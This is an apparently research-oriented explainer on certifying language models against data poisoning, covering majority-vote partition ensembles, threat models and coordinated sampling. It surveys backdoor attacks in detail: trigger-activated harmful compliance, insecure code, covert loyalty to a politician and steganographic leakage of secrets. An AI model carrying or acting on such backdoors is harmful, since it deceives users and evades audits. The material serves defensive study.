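# What a poisoning robustness guarantee can mean for open-ended language generation

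## Poisoning, backdoors and the majority-vote certificate

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds, removes or rewrites some of a model's training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Sometimes the attack creates a backdoor, so the model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a trigger, which can be a particular word, phrase or condition. The model works normally on other prompts, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor.

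*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of such attacks, dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed the labels of those pictures to a class they chose. The classifier then put any picture with the patch into that class. In a language model, a trigger phrase can switch off refusals or spoil the summary of any document that contains the phrase. An attacker can poison training data without breaking into any system. Some publishers of training sets distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and an attacker can buy some of the domains on the list and replace what they serve.

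Defenders have tried filtering the data, reconstructing the trigger and inspecting the finished model. Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, describe the result as a game of cat and mouse, in which stronger attacks quickly break each new defense. A certificate is meant to end that game within a limit. It is a proof that a stated property of the output holds for every attack that changes at most r training records, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The number r is the poisoning budget.

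### How a language model produces text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Strictly, the model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words, though English tokens mostly coincide with words. Given "So long and thanks for", a good model gives "all" a high probability and "wasn't" a low one.

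The network does not compute these probabilities directly. It first computes a score u for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p(w) = exp(u_w / τ) / Σ_v exp(u_v / τ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with a vocabulary of four words, "all", "the", "your" and "that", with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Lowering τ to 0.1 raises the probability of "all" to 0.95. Raising τ to 10 makes the four words almost equally likely, with probabilities from 0.27 down to 0.23.

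A decoding method then picks the next token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same model with the same prompt produces the same text every time. Sampling, which most deployed systems use, draws a token at random according to the probabilities and gives more varied prose. Either way, the new token is added to the context, and the model uses the longer context to calculate the probabilities for the following token. Once "all" is added, for example, the probability that the next word is "the" rises to 0.77.

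A guarantee that an output "stays the same" has a clear meaning under greedy decoding but not under sampling, where two runs of the same unpoisoned model can produce different outputs.

### Where poisoned records can enter

Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a modern language model into four stages, and a "record" means something different in each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in text taken mostly from the web, so a record is a web page or other document. In supervised fine-tuning (also called instruction tuning), the model still learns by predicting the next token, but a record is an instruction paired with a good response. In preference training, a record is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and training adjusts the model toward the chosen one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, a record is a problem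 with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem, and the model receives a reward for getting it right.

Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning in the first three. Anyone can publish on the web, and developers often gather instructions and preference judgments from many people, any of whom could be hostile.

### What the attacker knows and may do

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, set out a threat model that is typical of this literature and deliberately generous to the attacker. The attacker knows the model's architecture, the full training set, the order of training and every setting of the training procedure. The changed records may contain anything at all. The only limit is on how many there are. If D is the original training set and D′ the poisoned one, the attacker may choose any D′ that satisfies

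|D △ D′| ≤ r

where D △ D′, the symmetric difference, is the collection of records that appear in one set but not in the other. Adding a record costs one unit of r, and so does removing one. Altering a record costs two, because the old version disappears and a new version appears.

The budget r is a number of records, not a percentage. A budget of 100 is one percent of a fine-tuning set of 10,000 records but a negligible fraction of a pretraining corpus. A bound on changed records also does not cover model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's weights and then offers the model for download.

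The defender doesn't have to start from clean data, as Ghitu and Wicker point out for the voting method below. If someone has already slipped r bad records into the defender's data, the clean dataset that the defender would otherwise have had lies within distance r of the actual one, because the distance between two datasets is the same in both directions. So if the certificate shows that no dataset within distance r gives a different answer, the clean data would have given the same answer too.

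### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020) built a certificate of this kind for classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA), and most later work on text starts from their method. DPA keeps any one record from influencing more than a small part of the system.

The defender chooses a number of parts, n, and a hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning a record into a whole number. The remainder when that number is divided by n determines which part the record goes into. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as the hash. The rule must depend only on the record itself. If the defender instead assigned records to the parts in rotation, following file order, one extra record at the top of the file would shift all the later ones and change every part.

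Next the defender trains one model on each part. These shard models form the partition ensemble. Training has to be deterministic, meaning that the same set of records always yields the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the records within each part and fix the random seed. To classify an input, the defender runs all n shard models on it, counts each model's label as one vote and returns the label with the most votes. A fixed order of labels settles ties.

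The certificate follows from counting. Let the winning label have V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂. Adding or removing one record changes the contents of one part. The other n − 1 parts hold the same records as before, so they produce the same models and the same votes. With a budget of r, then, the attacker can change at most r votes. The most damaging use of a vote is to move it from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. After r such moves the count stands at V₁ − r against V₂ + r, and the winner is still ahead if

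V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2r + 1

A lead of exactly 2r ends in a tie, which is safe only when the fixed order favors the original winner. Levine and Feizi's theorem includes that case, so it sometimes certifies one more record than the inequality does.

The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single changed record gives the attacker complete control over the shard model trained on it, so the guarantee holds regardless of how neural networks learn. It also holds if the attacker knows the hash function. Such an attacker can try to place each bad record in a shard whose model votes for the winner, but the bound already covers the case where every attempt succeeds.

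Altering a record can change two votes. If the original hashes to part 4 and its replacement to part 11, the models trained on both parts may vote differently. Each alteration therefore counts as two units of r, and withstanding k arbitrary alterations requires a lead of 4k + 1 votes. If the attacker can change only the labels of images and the hash ignores labels, the altered record stays in its part, so the alteration can change only one vote and counts as one unit.

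For example, an ensemble of 20 shard models might sort messages into "harassment", "spam" and "acceptable". For one message, 13 models return "harassment", 5 "acceptable" and 2 "spam". The lead is 8, and the largest r with 2r + 1 ≤ 8 is 3, so the certificate covers three added records. At worst, these would change the count to 10 against 8, and the label would survive. Four could produce a tie at 9 votes each, which the tie rule would decide, and five could overturn the label. The certificate also covers one altered record plus one added record, but not two altered records, since these could affect four shards.

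Suppose the votes for another message split 8, 7 and 5. The same label wins with a lead of 1, but the certified budget is zero because one well-placed record might switch a vote from the winner to the runner-up. Both messages went through the same ensemble with the same training data, but this type of certificate applies to a single input, and its size depends on how much the shard models agree on that input. A message with a trigger is a separate input with its own vote count. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the method protects against backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on a model trained on unpoisoned data.

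### What the first experiments certified

Levine and Feizi tested the method on two standard datasets of small images, MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images, all color photographs, in ten classes). They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the ensemble both labels correctly and certifies at a given budget. The median budget in the table is the budget at which certified accuracy is 50%.

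| Dataset | Parts (n) | Median certified budget (r) | Accuracy of the ensemble | Average accuracy of one shard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.52% | 23.20% |

In 2020 these were the first certificates against general poisoning of this kind. On MNIST, an attacker could add 509 images, 0.85% of the training set, and half of the test images would provably still be labelled correctly. On CIFAR-10 the budget was 9 images, about 0.02% of the training set. Splitting the data into more parts raises the limit on r, which can never exceed n/2, but gives each shard model less to learn from. On CIFAR-10, the harder task, the loss from weaker models outweighed the gain from extra votes.

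In the MNIST row with 3,000 parts, each shard model was trained on about 20 images and was wrong half the time, yet the ensemble was right on 93% of the test set. Voting works so well for digits because correct votes all go to the same digit, while wrong votes can be split among the other nine.

A certified budget is a lower bound on the number of poisoned records an attack needs, and real attacks often need more. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor in a much larger image collection, with a black square as the trigger. They split the data into 16 parts, so no certificate could cover more than 8 records. When they poisoned 32 of the 1.28 million images, the trigger worked on 23% of test images against the ensemble, compared with 70% against a single model trained on all the data. With 384 poisoned images, it worked on 97% against the ensemble and 98% against the single model. The defense may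 still help beyond the certified budget, but nobody can say in advance how much.

Two refinements of this method give larger certificates. Finite Aggregation, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), splits the data more finely and reuses each piece in several overlapping training sets. This raised the share of certified test images by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST and 3.87 on CIFAR-10. The run-off election of Rezaei and colleagues holds a second round between the two leading labels, so models that voted for a losing label in the first round (the two votes for "spam" above) still count. It raised the certified share by up to 4.79 points on MNIST and 4.73 on CIFAR-10.

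### The assumption about labels

All of these methods assume a fixed list of labels. With ten digits or three message categories, the shard models have few ways to differ, and two models that both recognize a seven return the same label. Free text has no such list. Ghitu and Wicker take a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a response of about 100 tokens as typical, which makes roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses. The theorem would still hold if a defender treated each response as a label, but two shard models that gave the same correct answer in slightly different words would then vote for different labels. If 20 models returned 20 different texts, the lead would be zero, and so would the certified budget.

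## What a certificate must say to rule out a backdoor

Researchers have proposed several ways to make the vote work for free text, and these provide different guarantees. To compare them, we need to define exactly what a planted backdoor is and what a proof must cover to rule one out.

### Triggered prompts and bad outputs

*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) defines a backdoor as a pair of operations. One turns a clean input into a triggered input, and the other turns an output into the one the attacker wants. For free text, where a prompt has many acceptable answers and many bad ones, two sets are easier to work with. Let T be the set of triggered prompts and U the set of bad outputs, and write p_D(U | x) for the probability that a system trained on dataset D answers prompt x with some text in U. An attacker who changes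 D into D′ has planted a backdoor if

p_D′(U | x) is much higher than p_D(U | x) for prompts x in T, and about the same for other prompts.

Under greedy decoding both probabilities are either 0 or 1, and a perfect backdoor moves the value from 0 to 1 everywhere in T.

The set T can be broad. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which T contains every prompt where the programmer's existing code follows a particular formatting style. An automatic formatter supplies the style, so the programmer never types a trigger word. U contains every program in which a detector finds a chosen security flaw. One of the paper's models wrote flawed code for 95% of the triggered prompts. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) lists other triggers that are not fixed words, including sentence structure, a concept and a date.

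T also need not match the attacker's examples. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) found that a backdoor could respond to triggers that appeared nowhere in the poisoned data. By contrast, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the strings it tested that resembled the trigger left the model's behavior normal. So a defender who finds the poisoned records still doesn't know exactly which prompts are dangerous.

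Sometimes the condition that triggers a backdoor lies outside the prompt. *FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) exploits the fact that different chips round the same calculation slightly differently. The attack alters a model's weights so that, given identical prompts, the model is three times as likely to write vulnerable code on the targeted hardware. This is model poisoning rather than data poisoning, but it shows that x has to include everything the output depends on.

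### Five test backdoors

Five kinds of attack from the literature differ enough in T and U to test any proposed guarantee.

| Backdoor | Triggered prompts (T) | Bad outputs (U) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Any text followed by a trigger string | Gibberish |
| B | Harmful requests followed by a trigger | Any answer that complies |
| C | Programming tasks that meet some condition | Any code with an exploitable flaw |
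| D | Questions with a trigger phrase or on a chosen topic | Responses that favor a named company or politician |
| E | Prompts that contain a secret | Ordinary-looking text that encodes the secret |

Souly and colleagues planted backdoor A in models they pretrained from scratch, following a 2024 attack by Zhang and colleagues. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a normal document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They measured the result by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. Text is already visibly degraded when perplexity rises by 50, and their successful attacks raised it by more than 200.

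Backdoor B was planted by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The training data paired harmful questions with refusals when the trigger was absent and with harmful answers when it was present. Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor of this kind through preference data in 2023.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of backdoor C in which a programmer is working with Flask, a Python toolkit for websites. A clean model completes the code with the function `render_template()`. When its trigger appears, the backdoored model instead writes `jinja2.Template().render()`, which looks just as reasonable but bypasses Flask's protection against malicious scripts. An earlier attack, *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), taught a model to suggest insecure code without putting the full insecure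 code in the poisoned data.

Fu and colleagues are the main source for backdoor D. They poisoned 3% of a preference dataset by adding "What do you think?" to the user's question and rewriting the preferred response to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. After the trigger, poisoned Llama-2-7b mentioned the target more often than a clean model did, by 96 percentage points for Trump and 95 for Starbucks, but only 4 for Tesla. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) describes an earlier version of the backdoor, which steered the sentiment of responses about Joe Biden or OpenAI.

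Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) describe backdoor E in *TrojanStego*. They fine-tuned models to encode a secret from the prompt in binary by choosing tokens whose number in the vocabulary is even for each 0 and odd for each 1. Anyone who knows the scheme can read the secret from the published text. Their Llama model transmitted all 32 bits correctly in 87% of cases when the secret was new but the request was familiar from training, and in 56% when both were new.

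"Ordinary-looking" slightly overstates it for this version, since people who knew that some texts might be compromised classified about 80% of individual texts correctly. But *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) points to schemes whose hidden messages provably escape any inspection of the text. Meier and colleagues also assumed an attacker who fine-tunes the model and then publishes it. An attacker who can only poison data would have to get similar examples into somebody else's training set.

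### What the proof has to cover

A certificate rules out the backdoor (T, U) within a poisoning budget r if it puts a useful upper bound on

p_D′(U | x) for every D′ with |D △ D′| ≤ r and every x in T.

The condition on D′ is the familiar one from classification. The condition on x is harder to meet because the defender doesn't know T. One solution is to prove a bound that holds for every possible prompt, so the defender doesn't have to identify the triggered ones. The other is to compute a certificate for each prompt when a user sends it, whatever it contains.

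The set U must include every wording of the bad output. A proof that a model can't produce one particular sentence of harmful instructions doesn't rule out its paraphrases. A list of forbidden strings can't cover backdoor A, because the gibberish is random and practically never repeats. Exact matching works badly even for code, which is more regular than prose. Yan and colleagues tested BAIT, a scanner that looks for a bad output that a model repeats token by token. Even when given the first token of the bad code, BAIT recovered the rest in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models, partly because the same flaw turned up with different variable and file names. Some attackers also rewrite the flaw so that standard code analyzers miss it. A proof that the analyzer will find nothing could then be correct while the code is still exploitable.

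### Relative and absolute guarantees

An absolute guarantee puts a fixed ceiling on bad outputs:

p_D′(U | x) ≤ ε

If the system is deterministic, ε can be zero, and the guarantee is that the bad output never occurs within the budget. A relative guarantee compares the poisoned system with the system that clean data would have produced. Its strictest form is

F_D′(x) = F_D(x)

where F_D(x) is the output of the system trained on D. The majority-vote certificate has this form. A looser relative guarantee allows the probability of a bad output to grow by at most a stated factor c:

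p_D′(U | x) ≤ c · p_D(U | x)

Suppose c is 3. If the clean model produces a bad output once in 10,000 tries, poisoning can raise that to at most three in 10,000, which is nearly as good as an absolute guarantee. If the clean model does so 40% of the time, the bound is 120%, which rules out nothing.

Clean models sometimes misbehave on particular prompts in ways that look like a backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, on 50 programming tasks. The model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases, and in 27.2% when the system prompt added that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to do this, and suggests that it may be an unintended side effect of political training. *Securing Code Understanding*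 (2026) calls such weaknesses in code models "natural backdoors" to distinguish them from those that an attacker injects.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a similar effect in a laboratory setting. The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, using a system prompt throughout training that described the model as a malicious assistant. Earlier work had found that training with this prompt reduces the model's misbehavior in later standard tests. But the fine-tuned model still misbehaved under some harmless system prompts that nobody had chosen as triggers, including one that described it as a direct, honest assistant.

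Suppose all 20 shard models in an ensemble have learned, from ordinary data alone, to write the same insecure function whenever a prompt mentions Tibet. The vote is unanimous, so the relative certificate is as strong as it can be. It correctly proves that an attacker with nine records couldn't have caused this output, but the output is still insecure. Wang and Feizi exclude this case by assuming that the trigger has no effect without poisoning.

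Even so, a guarantee of identical output has a large advantage, because nobody has to define U. If the text is exactly what the clean system would have written, poisoning has added no bad output in any wording, including kinds the defender never thought of. An absolute guarantee rules out only the texts that its definition of U covers. For backdoor E the defender can't write that definition, because only the attacker knows the code that determines which texts encode the secret. For backdoor B a defender can at least try to define compliance, and would probably want the absolute guarantee, since an answer with instructions for a weapon is harmful whether or not poisoning caused it.

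Backdoor D makes little sense without a comparison to a clean model. A clean model mentions Tesla when somebody asks about electric cars, and guaranteeing that it never does would only make its answers worse. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, therefore define a secret loyalty as a measurable rise, over the baseline, in the probability of outputs that favor one actor, and only when some condition holds. They trained models to encourage extremist users to take harmful actions that would help a particular politician. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the condition, the smallest trained model showed the behavior in 40% of audits, while the same model without this training produced loyal-looking outputs in 70%, so somebody looking at the outputs alone could easily have picked the wrong model.

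### Certificates at run time and rates on a test set

The majority-vote theorem applies to whatever prompt the ensemble receives. Take 20 shard models that vote only on whether to refuse a request. An attacker plants backdoor B by adding records to the training data, each in a different shard, and suppose that every such record succeeds in turning its shard model. The votes on one harmful request, with and without the trigger, then look like this:

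| Poisoned records | Refuse–comply, no trigger | Refuse–comply, with trigger | Result with trigger | Certified budget with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20–0 | 20–0 | Refuses | 9 |
| 3 | 20–0 | 17–3 | Refuses | 6 |
| 8 | 20–0 | 12–8 | Refuses | 1 |
| 12 | 20–0 | 8–12 | Complies | 1 |
| 20 | 20–0 | 0–20 | Complies | 9 |

The defender sees only the votes and doesn't know how many records are bad. With three poisoned records, the vote on the triggered prompt certifies a budget of 6. The clean dataset is only three records away from the actual one, so by the theorem the clean ensemble must give the same result. This proof doesn't require the defender to know the trigger, or even that there is one. A large vote margin on a triggered prompt therefore guarantees that the output matches the clean ensemble's, as long as the number of poisoned records is within the certified budget.

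The proviso matters because with 20 poisoned records the vote is again unanimous, this time for complying, and the certified budget is 9. The theorem still holds, since the clean dataset is 20 records away, outside the certificate's range. But a defender who took unanimity as a sign of clean data would be wrong. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 poisoned documents, so this could plausibly happen to a small ensemble.

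A defender using such certificates has to fix a minimum budget in advance and decide what the system does when an answer falls below it. Usually the system abstains, meaning it returns no answer. If the defender in the example requires a budget of 5, the system returns nothing for the triggered prompt when 8 or 12 records are poisoned. The attacker can still make the system abstain on triggered prompts, but would have to corrupt 16 of the 20 shard models to get a harmful answer through. Ghitu and Wicker imagine a finance assistant that attaches a certified budget to the details of a proposed money transfer, so that a person can check those with low budgets by hand. The votes also have to come from the machines that serve the answer, since an audit on one kind of hardware may not carry over to another, as Loose and colleagues showed.

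Instead, papers mostly report how often certification succeeds on a test set. Ghitu and Wicker, for instance, report the share of test prompts whose first token no attacker within the budget can change, and the average length of the certified opening. These figures are useful for comparing methods. In the example, though, the certified rate can't distinguish a clean ensemble from one that complies with every triggered request. The vote without the trigger is 20–0 in every row, so a test set of ordinary harmful requests would give a certified rate of 100% at a budget of 9, whether the data contained no poisoned records or 20.

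Real backdoors come close to this pattern, since attackers design them to. Without the trigger, most of the models that Fu and colleagues poisoned mentioned the target at a rate within 2 percentage points of a clean model's. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a pretraining attack, the poisoned model gave its secret response to the secret prompt, but not to regular prompts or strings of random characters. A bigger test set of ordinary prompts wouldn't help much, because a certified rate is an estimate for prompts like those in the test set, and the attacker picks prompts that aren't like them.

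A bound that covers every prompt avoids this difficulty. Kalai and colleagues give such a guarantee for combining several models, and it holds for any set U. But the guarantee is relative to the models being combined, so if they all produce bad outputs on a prompt, the combined system does too.

### Are triggered backdoors still an open challenge?

Ghitu and Wicker end their paper by listing triggered backdoors among the "critical open challenges" that their certificates don't resolve. This seems to understate what certificates computed at run time cover. They define stability for a given prompt x and every dataset within the budget, and neither the definition nor the proof requires x to be free of triggers. If poisoning created the trigger, the votes on the triggered prompt already reflect it. Their threat model supports this reading, since it treats triggers as a possible consequence of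 poisoning and not as a separate ability of the attacker.

The caution is justified for their test-set rates, which give no information about an unknown trigger, and for an attacker who can both poison the data and write part of the prompt. The certificate compares two datasets on the same prompt, so it doesn't cover how adding a trigger to the prompt changes the output. If the attacker appends a jailbreak, which is text that gets even clean models to comply with harmful requests, the clean ensemble complies and the certificate only proves that the poisoned ensemble does too.

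For attacks larger than the certified budget, the only evidence comes from experiments. Ghitu and Wicker tried backdoor D with 10% of the preference data poisoned, and their ensemble of 20 models kept the attack's success rate below 6%, compared with more than 40% for the worst-affected single models. A vote among 20 models can't certify robustness to more than 10 poisoned records, so this result is encouraging evidence about one attack but doesn't prove that the ensemble would resist others.

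## Why votes split when the output is text

Exact matching can split the votes of shard models that agree on a fact. Suppose 20 shard models, none of them trained on a poisoned record, answer the question "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?"

| Answer | Votes |
|---|---|
| "Water boils at 100 °C." | 6 |
| "It boils at 100 °C." | 5 |
| "At 100 °C." | 5 |
| "100 °C." | 4 |

All 20 answers are right, but the models worded them differently, so the lead is 1 and the certified budget is zero. If the models had used the same words, the lead would be 20 and the certified budget would be nine records.

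The split also makes the ensemble easier to attack. Suppose an attacker takes over five shard models and makes them write "Water boils at 90 °C." If two of the five would have voted for the leading answer and one for each of the other three, the correct answers are left with 4, 4, 4 and 3 votes. The false answer wins with 5, although 15 of the 20 models still give the right temperature. If all 20 models had originally given the same correct answer, the attacker would need to take over 11 to win outright.

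Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Hot PATE*, give the general arithmetic. With n models and m equally good answers, each answer gets about n/m votes, so on average

V₁ − V₂ ≈ n/m − n/m = 0

Chance makes the split a little uneven, but adding models doesn't help much. If each of the n models picks one of the m answers at random, the typical gap between two given answers is about √(2n/m) votes. For four answers, that is about 3 votes with 20 models and 32 votes with 2,000, so using 100 times as many models makes the gap only 10 times as large. Longer answers also make m enormous. With 10,000 equally likely texts, the chance that at least two of 20 models return the same one is below 2%.

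### Different wordings and random draws

Votes split for two reasons. The first is that the shard models learned from different records, so their most probable wordings differ. One model's most probable answer starts with "Water" and another's with "It", so they disagree even under greedy decoding.

The other reason is random sampling, which can split the votes of identical models. Ghitu and Wicker had their 20 shard models sample at a temperature of 0.25 when they measured stability. At that temperature, the textbook's four-word example gives "all" a probability of 0.76 and "the" 0.23. If 20 copies of that model each sampled a word, about 15 would pick "all" and 5 would pick "the". The average lead would be about 11 votes, enough to certify five records instead of nine. Some of the disagreement in Ghitu and Wicker's experiments may therefore come from sampling rather than the training data.

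Greedy decoding does not fully remove this randomness on ordinary servers, though in theory it should. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The server's rounding errors depend on how many requests it handles at once, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. With a version of the software that always does the arithmetic in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

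### Voting on phrases

Ghitu and Wicker propose voting on phrases of a fixed length. Each shard model writes L tokens on its own, and the whole string counts as one vote:

F(x) = the string y of L tokens with the largest Σ_i 1[f_i(x) = y]

Here f_i(x) is the string that model i outputs, and the bracket equals 1 if that string is exactly y and 0 otherwise. The majority-vote certificate applies unchanged. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens, but only the few that receive votes matter.

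A short phrase can win by a wide margin, but votes scatter as the text gets longer. Suppose that at each position, 95% of the models that have matched the leading text so far write the same next token. With 20 models, the expected number still matching is 19 after one token, about 15 after five, about 7 after 20 and about 0.1 after 100.

The Feynman experiment had the same pattern. All 1,000 runs agreed on the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", which is also true. The most common full 1,000-token answer appeared only 78 times. If these runs were the votes of 1,000 shard models, the vote on the 103rd token would certify 491 records, and the vote on the whole text could certify 32 at most. Ghitu and Wicker consider phrases of 5 to 20 tokens workable and expect weak guarantees for full responses.

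Ghitu and Wicker tested five-token phrases with two ensembles of 20 shard models each, one built on OLMo-1B and the other on Gemma2-2B. The first two phrases got about the same stability certificates as voting on single tokens, but the third, fourth and fifth were clearly more robust. This is surprising, because the models have had more chances to diverge by then. Reading the answers, they found that the models tended to fall back on a stock apology or refusal, which made the later phrases match. They think small shards strengthen the effect, because each model has less data to learn from.

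A high certified rate can therefore mean that the models agree on uninformative answers. Twenty models that answered every question with the same apology would get the maximum budget of nine on every prompt. The apology would be a good response to a request for weapon instructions but a useless one to a question about boiling water. Certified rates are hard to interpret without the share of refusals and some measure of how helpful the answers are on the same prompts.

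Robust later phrases don't lengthen the certified text, because the smallest budget of any phrase limits the certificate for the whole text. If five consecutive phrases have budgets of 2, 3, 7, 8 and 8, the certificate for all 25 tokens covers two records.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, describe a similar problem in measuring disagreement among 128 models fine-tuned from GPT-2 small. Greedy decoding produced degenerate text, which makes models agree, so the measurements come out too low. Ordinary sampling makes them too high, because random draws can differ even when the models agree. Their solution was to have the models sample using the same random numbers.

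### Sampling with shared random numbers

Cohen and colleagues call this coordinated sampling, and the technique itself is decades old. They apply it to PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which uses a partition ensemble to protect the privacy of sensitive training records. The models choose each token as follows:

1. For every token j in the vocabulary, draw a random number u_j from the exponential distribution with mean 1. All the models use the same numbers.
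2. Each model divides its own probability for each token, p_j, by u_j, and votes for the token with the largest result.
3. Count the votes.

The token with the largest p_j/u_j also has the smallest u_j/p_j, so we can think of the choice as a race in which token j finishes at time u_j/p_j. When the u_j are exponential random numbers, token j finishes first with probability p_j, so each model, taken alone, still samples from its own distribution. But the models share the same u_j, so a small u_j favors token j in all of them, and models with similar distributions usually pick the same token.

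Suppose 20 models all give the four openings "Water", "It", "At" and "100" a probability of 0.25 each. If each model samples with its own random numbers, each opening gets about five votes. If the models share the same random numbers, all 20 produce the same opening, perhaps "It" in one run and "At" in the next. That opening leads by 20 votes every time, and over many runs the answers are as varied as with separate random numbers.

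When two models have different distributions p and q, how often they agree depends on the total variation distance:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_j |p_j − q_j|

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. Cohen and colleagues give the probability that the two models pick the same token as

(1 − TV) / (1 + TV)

Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, prove that for this way of sampling the formula is a guaranteed minimum, and that the exact probability is often higher:

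P(same token) = Σ_j 1 / Σ_i max(p_i/p_j, q_i/q_j)

The outer sum runs over the tokens that both models can produce. In one of their examples, put into words here, one model opens with "Water" or "It" with probability 1/2 each, and the other with "Water", "It" or "At" with probability 1/3 each. The distance is ½(1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3, so the guaranteed minimum probability of agreement is 1/2. Because each model's options are equally likely, it picks the one with the smallest random number. The models agree unless "At" has the smallest of the three, so the true probability is 2/3. With separate draws it would be 1/3.

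*Optimality of Correlated Sampling Strategies* (2016) proves that no other way of using shared random numbers can guarantee more than this minimum for every pair of distributions. Daliri and colleagues give a short argument for the case of three models that each choose evenly between two of three tokens, with a different token missing from each. No token is available to all three, so at most one pair can match on any draw, and therefore some pair agrees at most a third of the time. The distance between any two of these models is 1/2, for which the formula also gives 1/3.

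Real language models usually do better. Daliri and colleagues compared 27-billion-parameter and 2-billion-parameter Gemma models and found that their agreement was often close to 1 − TV. No method can achieve higher agreement, even if it gives each model access to the other's probabilities.

Cohen and colleagues measured the effect on whole ensembles. In one test, they gave each of 10,000 copies of a Llama model a list of numbers that people on "planet Z" eat for breakfast, and each copy had to name one. Every list had the same 100 numbers plus one private number. When the copies sampled independently, the most popular number got about 3% of the votes. With shared randomness, some number got more than 25% in most draws.

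In a more natural test, 512 copies, each prompted with different examples, wrote new instructions for a chatbot. With shared numbers, the leading token was consistently ahead by more than 40% of the votes, or at least 205 of 512. If shard models produced a lead of 205 votes, the certificate for that token would cover 102 records.

### Why the certificate still applies

The proof by Levine and Feizi needs deterministic votes. Sampling seems to break this condition, but coordinated sampling restores it once the shared numbers are fixed. Write ρ for the full set of numbers u_j. Given ρ, model i votes for the token with the largest p_j/u_j, and p_j depends only on the prompt and on the records in shard i. Changing one record changes one shard and therefore at most one vote. The old counting argument then gives, whenever V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2r + 1,

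F_D′(x, ρ) = F_D(x, ρ) for every D′ with |D △ D′| ≤ r

So with these random numbers, the clean ensemble would have produced the same token. This holds even if the attacker knows ρ in advance, because the argument covers every possible change to the data.

This also gives "stays the same" a meaning for sampled output. The two ensembles can differ only on draws where the lead is too small, so for any set U of bad tokens,

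p_D′(U | x) ≤ p_D(U | x) + P(V₁ − V₂ < 2r + 1)

where the last probability is over the shared numbers. If 97% of draws give a large enough lead, poisoning can raise the chance of a bad token by at most 3 percentage points.

Three conditions apply. The defender must not derive ρ from the training data, or one changed record could alter every vote. The servers need the reproducible arithmetic described above, which slowed a Thinking Machines test job from 26 seconds to 42. The shards must not overlap. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani put each record into 64 of their 128 training sets, which suits their privacy method, but one changed record could then flip half the votes, so a majority-vote certificate could not cover even a single changed record.

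Cohen and colleagues suggest redrawing the numbers after a close vote to get higher counts, but this also weakens the guarantee. Poisoned records can affect which votes are close, and so which draw the system uses. The certificate still holds for that draw, but the clean ensemble might have stopped at a different one.

### Wordings that only some models use

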